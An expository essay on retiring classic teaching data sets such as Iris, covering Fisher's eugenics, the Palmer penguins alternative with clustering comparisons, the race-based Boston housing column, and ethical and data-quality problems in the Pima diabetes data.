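In the 2019 talk, Cook told statisticians to use Iris in class if they wanted to look "not qualified" to teach, and in a paper if they wanted to suggest that their method "isn't useful". Cook also listed Pima diabetes, handwritten digits, Italian olive oils and Australian crabs as "abused" old data sets. Cook recommends fresh, local data instead, such as counts from pedestrian sensors, election results or sea levels.

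Horst and colleagues give several reasons to retire the Iris data set. The table comes with almost no documentation, and most people don't know what a sepal is. The three groups are exactly equal in size and no values are missing, so students get no practice with the problems they will meet in real data. Species is the only grouping, which limits the questions a class can ask. They also object to the table's link to eugenics, since Fisher published it in the *Annals of Eugenics*.

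The complaint about documentation is fair, though it applies more to the copies of the table than to the research. Anderson wrote over 50 pages on these species in 1936, but most users see only a short help page.

### Fisher and eugenics

Eugenics was the project of improving the human population by influencing who had children. Karl Pearson founded the *Annals of Eugenics* at University College London in 1925 and subtitled it "A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems". Fisher succeeded Pearson as professor of eugenics in 1933. The editorship traditionally went with the post, so Fisher published the iris paper in a journal he edited.

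Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues write in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* that Fisher had a lifelong interest in eugenics. He helped found a eugenics society as a student at Cambridge. A national society later paid him £100 a year for part of his time. In the 1920s he campaigned with it to legalise voluntary sterilisation of people then called "mental defectives".

The society publicised a calculation that Fisher made in 1924. Suppose a recessive gene with frequency q causes a condition, so that a share q² of the population has it. If nobody with the condition has children, the gene's frequency in the next generation is q/(1 + q). When 1% of people are affected, q is 0.1, and the share falls to (0.1/1.1)² = 0.83%, a reduction of 17.4%. The geneticist Reginald Punnett had already used the same model to show that later reductions would be slow, taking 22 generations to get from 1% to 0.1%.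 The arithmetic is correct, but the model is much too simple for mental disability, as Fisher pointed out. Parliament rejected the sterilisation bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89.

Fisher kept these views after the war. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a German geneticist involved with Nazi racial policy. Fisher wrote that the Nazis had sincerely wanted to improve the German population, above all through the "elimination of manifest defectives", and that he would have supported such a movement himself. In 1952 he asked UNESCO to say in its statement on race that human groups "differ in their innate capacity for intellectual and emotional development".

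### The dispute over honouring him

In 2020 undergraduates at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge, petitioned against a window that had honoured Fisher since 1989. Three weeks later the college council voted to remove it, as the University of Oxford's *A Backwards Book* recounts. Other institutions took his name off prizes and lectures.

Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues (2021) responded with a review of Fisher's writings, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*. Walter Bodmer had been one of Fisher's students. They point out that Fisher insisted on consent for sterilisation, that his eugenic arguments were mostly about social class, and that he worked closely with Indian statisticians and supported a Jewish refugee from Germany. They also correct the historian Richard Evans, who had mistaken 17% for Fisher's estimate of the proportion of Britons who were "defective". They conclude that Fisher's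 work does not support the view that he favoured racial discrimination, and that his contributions to science outweigh his eugenic ideas.

Some of their own evidence weakens this defence. Fisher sat on a government committee that proposed letting a parent or guardian consent for a patient who couldn't, so "voluntary" sterilisation could include people who had never agreed to it. They also quote a 1954 letter in which he regretted "propaganda in favour of miscegenation in North America", though he supported equal rights for all citizens in the same letter.

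History Reclaimed's *Statement on Sir Ronald A Fisher* argues that an interest in eugenics was common among intellectuals of the time and that in Britain it had no connection with race. The first claim is true of the early twentieth century, but by the 1930s leading British biologists were attacking eugenics in public, and Fisher didn't change his mind. The second claim is hard to accept given the subtitle Pearson gave the journal, although Fisher himself replaced it with one about "human populations".

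The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree mainly about what an honour means. Cain, in *What's Wrong With Fisher?*, supports a decision by a computational biology centre at University College London to drop Fisher's name. He argues that honouring Fisher for his statistics also seemed to celebrate his eugenics, and that Bodmer and colleagues missed this. Aylward and colleagues say they do not wish to dishonour Fisher, but they consider eugenics central to his science. *RA Fisher and the science of hatred*, a 2020 post on a statistics blog, says that his racism did not make him unusual and that statisticians were slow to recognise how central racism had been to their field.

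Fisher's support for eugenics doesn't make the iris measurements less accurate. Anderson collected them to find out how a plant species arose, and Fisher's paper used them to study that question. Dropping Iris wouldn't remove Fisher from a statistics course, because he also introduced the term "variance" and made the case for randomised experiments. People can use his methods without sharing his politics. Lionel Penrose, who succeeded him as professor, used Fisher's way of dividing up variation to argue against eugenics, and in 1954 renamed the journal *Annals of Eugenics* to *Annals of Human Genetics*.

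The argument for replacing Iris is therefore about teaching. Teachers choose which examples beginners see, and may reasonably prefer one that doesn't come with a citation to the *Annals of Eugenics*. Replacing Iris takes little work in a new course but more in old software. In the GitHub discussion *Discontinue the use of the iris dataset* (antaldaniel, 2025), an editor asked an R package's author to replace Iris because of its eugenics links. The author agreed to remove it gradually from the tutorials and was open to replacing it in the automated tests, but gave the tests a low priority because more than 100 would need rewriting. The author also wanted to balance the concerns of people who connect Iris with eugenics against those of people who dislike "censoring scientific history".

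### The Palmer penguins

Horst and two colleagues offer measurements of 344 penguins as the replacement for Iris. One of the colleagues, Kristen Gorman, collected them from 2007 to 2009 on islands in the Palmer Archipelago, Antarctica. The table lists each bird's bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass, along with its species, sex, island and year.

| | Iris | Penguins |
| --- | --- | --- |
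| Cases | 150 | 344 |
| Cases per species | 50, 50, 50 | 152 Adélie, 68 chinstrap, 124 gentoo |
| Missing values | none | 19 of 2,752 |
| Variance in two principal components | 95.81% | 88.15% |

The last row comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the rescaled measurements that varies most, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. If these two sums contain nearly all the variance, a two-dimensional plot of them loses very little information. Both data sets are suitable for teaching the method, though the penguins' four measurements are less redundant. The percentages don't measure how hard the species are to tell apart.

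Horst and colleagues also ran k-means clustering with three clusters on two measurements from each data set: petal length and width for the irises, and bill length and depth for the penguins. The table shows which clusters each species fell into.

| Species | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Irises* | | | |
| Setosa | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Versicolor | 2 | 48 | 0 |
| Virginica | 46 | 4 | 0 |
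| *Penguins* | | | |
| Adélie | 0 | 4 | 147 |
| Chinstrap | 9 | 54 | 5 |
| Gentoo | 116 | 6 | 1 |

The clusters match the species for 144 of 150 flowers (96.0%) and 317 of 342 birds (92.7%). Two other birds have no bill measurements. Chinstraps account for 14 of the 25 mismatches, so the penguins give a student more to explain than the irises do.

The penguin data also illustrate Simpson's paradox, in which a trend reverses when groups are combined. Within each species, longer bills tend to be deeper, but across all the birds, longer bills tend to be shallower. Iris has the same pattern, since sepal length and width are positively correlated within each species and slightly negatively correlated over all 150 flowers. Horst and colleagues nonetheless count the paradox as an advantage of the penguin data over Iris.

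### A better example, but not a harder test

The penguins data set fixes most of the problems with Iris as a teaching example. Its documentation is complete, its groups are unequal in size, and it has a few missing values to deal with. Leaving out the 11 birds with a missing value leaves 333.

The penguin data also record each bird's island. Adélies appear on all three islands, chinstraps only on Dream Island and gentoos only on Biscoe Island. A student can therefore compare Adélies with chinstraps or gentoos from the same island, and check how much Adélies differ between islands. Fisher's table does not allow such a check for versicolor and virginica.

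As a benchmark, the penguin data set has almost the same weakness as Iris. K-means makes the penguins look harder to classify than they are because it doesn't use the species names. A linear discriminant does use them, and the two bill measurements alone put Adélies and chinstraps about 3.9 within-species standard deviations apart, compared with 3.8 for versicolor and virginica on all four Iris measurements. Gentoos are easy to separate, so a linear discriminant that also uses flipper length and body mass should misclassify only about four of the 342 birds. McNemar's test can't show a significant difference with fewer than six disagreements between classifiers, at any sample size, so even a perfect classifier would probably not be significantly better.

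The table is also too small for OpenML-CC18, which requires at least 500 rows. The table has been online since 2020, so the training data of recent language models probably includes it.

### Have penguins displaced irises?

The penguins data became part of R itself with version 4.5.0, released on 11 April 2025 (R-bloggers, *What’s new in R 4.5.0?*, 2025). TidyTuesday, a weekly data exercise for R users, marked the occasion with *Base R Penguins* (2025). The proposal to R's developers, *Add penguins and penguins_raw to datasets package*, explained that a separate package wasn't enough because R's own examples could use penguins in place of irises only if every copy of R included them. It left that replacement to a later patch. The R Project's help page calls the penguins an alternative to Iris, and R still includes both.

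Use of the penguin data has grown. By the time of their 2022 paper, Horst and colleagues counted over 462,000 downloads of their package since July 2020, or probably 20,000 to 30,000 a month. In March 2026, R Observatory's *palmerpenguins* showed 95,600 downloads in 30 days. The package listing, *Palmer Archipelago (Antarctica) Penguin Data*, later reported 123,180 downloads for one month of 2026 and named 71 other packages that use this one. Automated tests probably make many of these downloads, but the counts leave out everyone who uses the copy of the data included in R.

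There is no comparable evidence that Iris has declined. R doesn't count how often people load it. The UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository's log shows that the Iris file was the third most requested address on its site in April 2018, but that is too early to show any effect of the penguins. In November 2026 the repository still listed Iris first among its popular data sets, out of 690. *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2022) surveyed 200 papers on visualisation and found Iris in 12 of them, second only to MNIST, which appeared in 17. A repeat of that survey could show whether researchers are using Iris less.

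### Boston housing

The same survey found the Boston housing data in four papers. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld assembled the data for a 1978 study of how much people would pay for cleaner air. The table covers 506 census tracts and has 13 columns for predicting the typical house price. One of them, called B, is

B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²

where Bk is the Black share of the tract's population. The formula builds in an assumption that prices fall as the Black share rises towards 63% and then rise again beyond it. The original shares can't always be recovered from it, since a B of 100 could mean either 31% or 95%.

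Scikit-learn's developers began warning users about the Boston data set in 2021 and removed it in version 1.2 at the end of 2022. In their notice, they objected to the assumption behind B and suggested using house prices from California or from Ames, Iowa, instead. They also included code for downloading the Boston data from another site, for people who wanted to study or teach the ethical problem.

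Deleting only the column would not have removed race from the data, because other columns, such as the share of residents with low social status, are related to race, and the prices come from a segregated city. A teacher who explains this can make good use of the table, but a beginner who loads it to practise regression probably won't notice the problem.

### Pima diabetes

The Pima data describe 768 women from an Indigenous community in Arizona whose members call themselves Akimel O'odham, or River People. Radin (2017), in *Digital Natives*, traces the name "Pima" to Spanish settlers who misunderstood a phrase meaning "I don't know". The community had farmed with irrigation for centuries. In the 1870s and 1880s, upstream dams and diversions by non-Native farmers cut off its water, which devastated the community. By 1990 it had the highest recorded rate of type 2 diabetes of any geographically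 defined population.

Public health officials treated the reservation as a natural laboratory, and the US National Institutes of Health followed its residents for decades. Researchers later reused the measurements for work unrelated to diabetes. Radin learned of this reuse from a mathematician who tested algorithms on the Pima data while developing methods to predict manhole fires in New York. She argues that such reuse separates data from the people who provided it and repeats older patterns of taking resources from Indigenous communities. As a first step, she proposes learning how a data set came to exist before deciding who may use it and for what.

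The table also contains impossible values. Some women have a blood pressure or body mass index of zero, although UCI's index listed no values as missing. mlbench's *Pima Indians Diabetes Database*, the help page for a copy in R, describes a corrected version that marks zeros in five columns as missing. These include 374 of the 768 insulin values, so a classifier trained on the original file treats nearly half the women as having no insulin in their blood. Only 392 women have complete records.

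According to the mlbench page, UCI no longer seems to offer the Pima diabetes data, but they are still easy to get. The mlbench package includes both versions, and the Python library code in *Source code for torch_uncertainty.datasets.classification.tabular.pima_diabetes* downloads a copy from OpenML. TabArena also includes the data.

### Do retired data sets fall out of use?

The best evidence on whether withdrawing a data set ends its use comes from collections of images of people. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited three such collections. The creators of two, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had withdrawn them in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers kept using both because copies and derived data sets were still available.

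Sasha Luccioni and colleagues found several more cases of this in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022). They recommend that creators who withdraw a data set publish their reasons, a timetable and a way to appeal. They also want conferences and journals to check submissions for withdrawn data, and a central archive to record what has happened to each data set.

A journal can discourage the use of a data set without removing any copies. *Retrospective* (2025), which looks back on an influential 2007 paper about predicting software faults, reports that the editor of *Automated Software Engineering* now rejects without review papers based on data sets the editor collected in 2005. It calls such overused data "a graveyard of progress", though it still sees value in public reference problems. This approach could work better than deletion for research benchmarks, since researchers often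 choose a data set because they expect reviewers to accept it, but it wouldn't affect the use of classic data sets in teaching.

### Keeping old data with better documentation

*Standardness Clouds Meaning* (2024) argues for informed use of standard data sets rather than a ban. It assesses how well 15 papers that used MNIST and 15 that used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online messages, explained their choice of data set and examined the data. The papers were those that Google Scholar ranked highest, so the review can't show how common careless use is.

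Better documentation would easily solve several of the problems with Iris. A help page could state that the virginica came from a different colony, list the known errors in some copies, and cite Anderson's monograph. But notes have often failed when the faulty version remained the default, as with UCI's Iris file. Correcting the values, as scikit-learn did, works better.

Making the corrected table the default could fix the Pima zeros in the same way. Radin's objection needs a different answer, because it concerns the community's say over its own data. She points to the San people of southern Africa, who published a code of research ethics in 2017. They refuse to give general permission for reuse, so researchers must keep to the purposes named in the original agreement.
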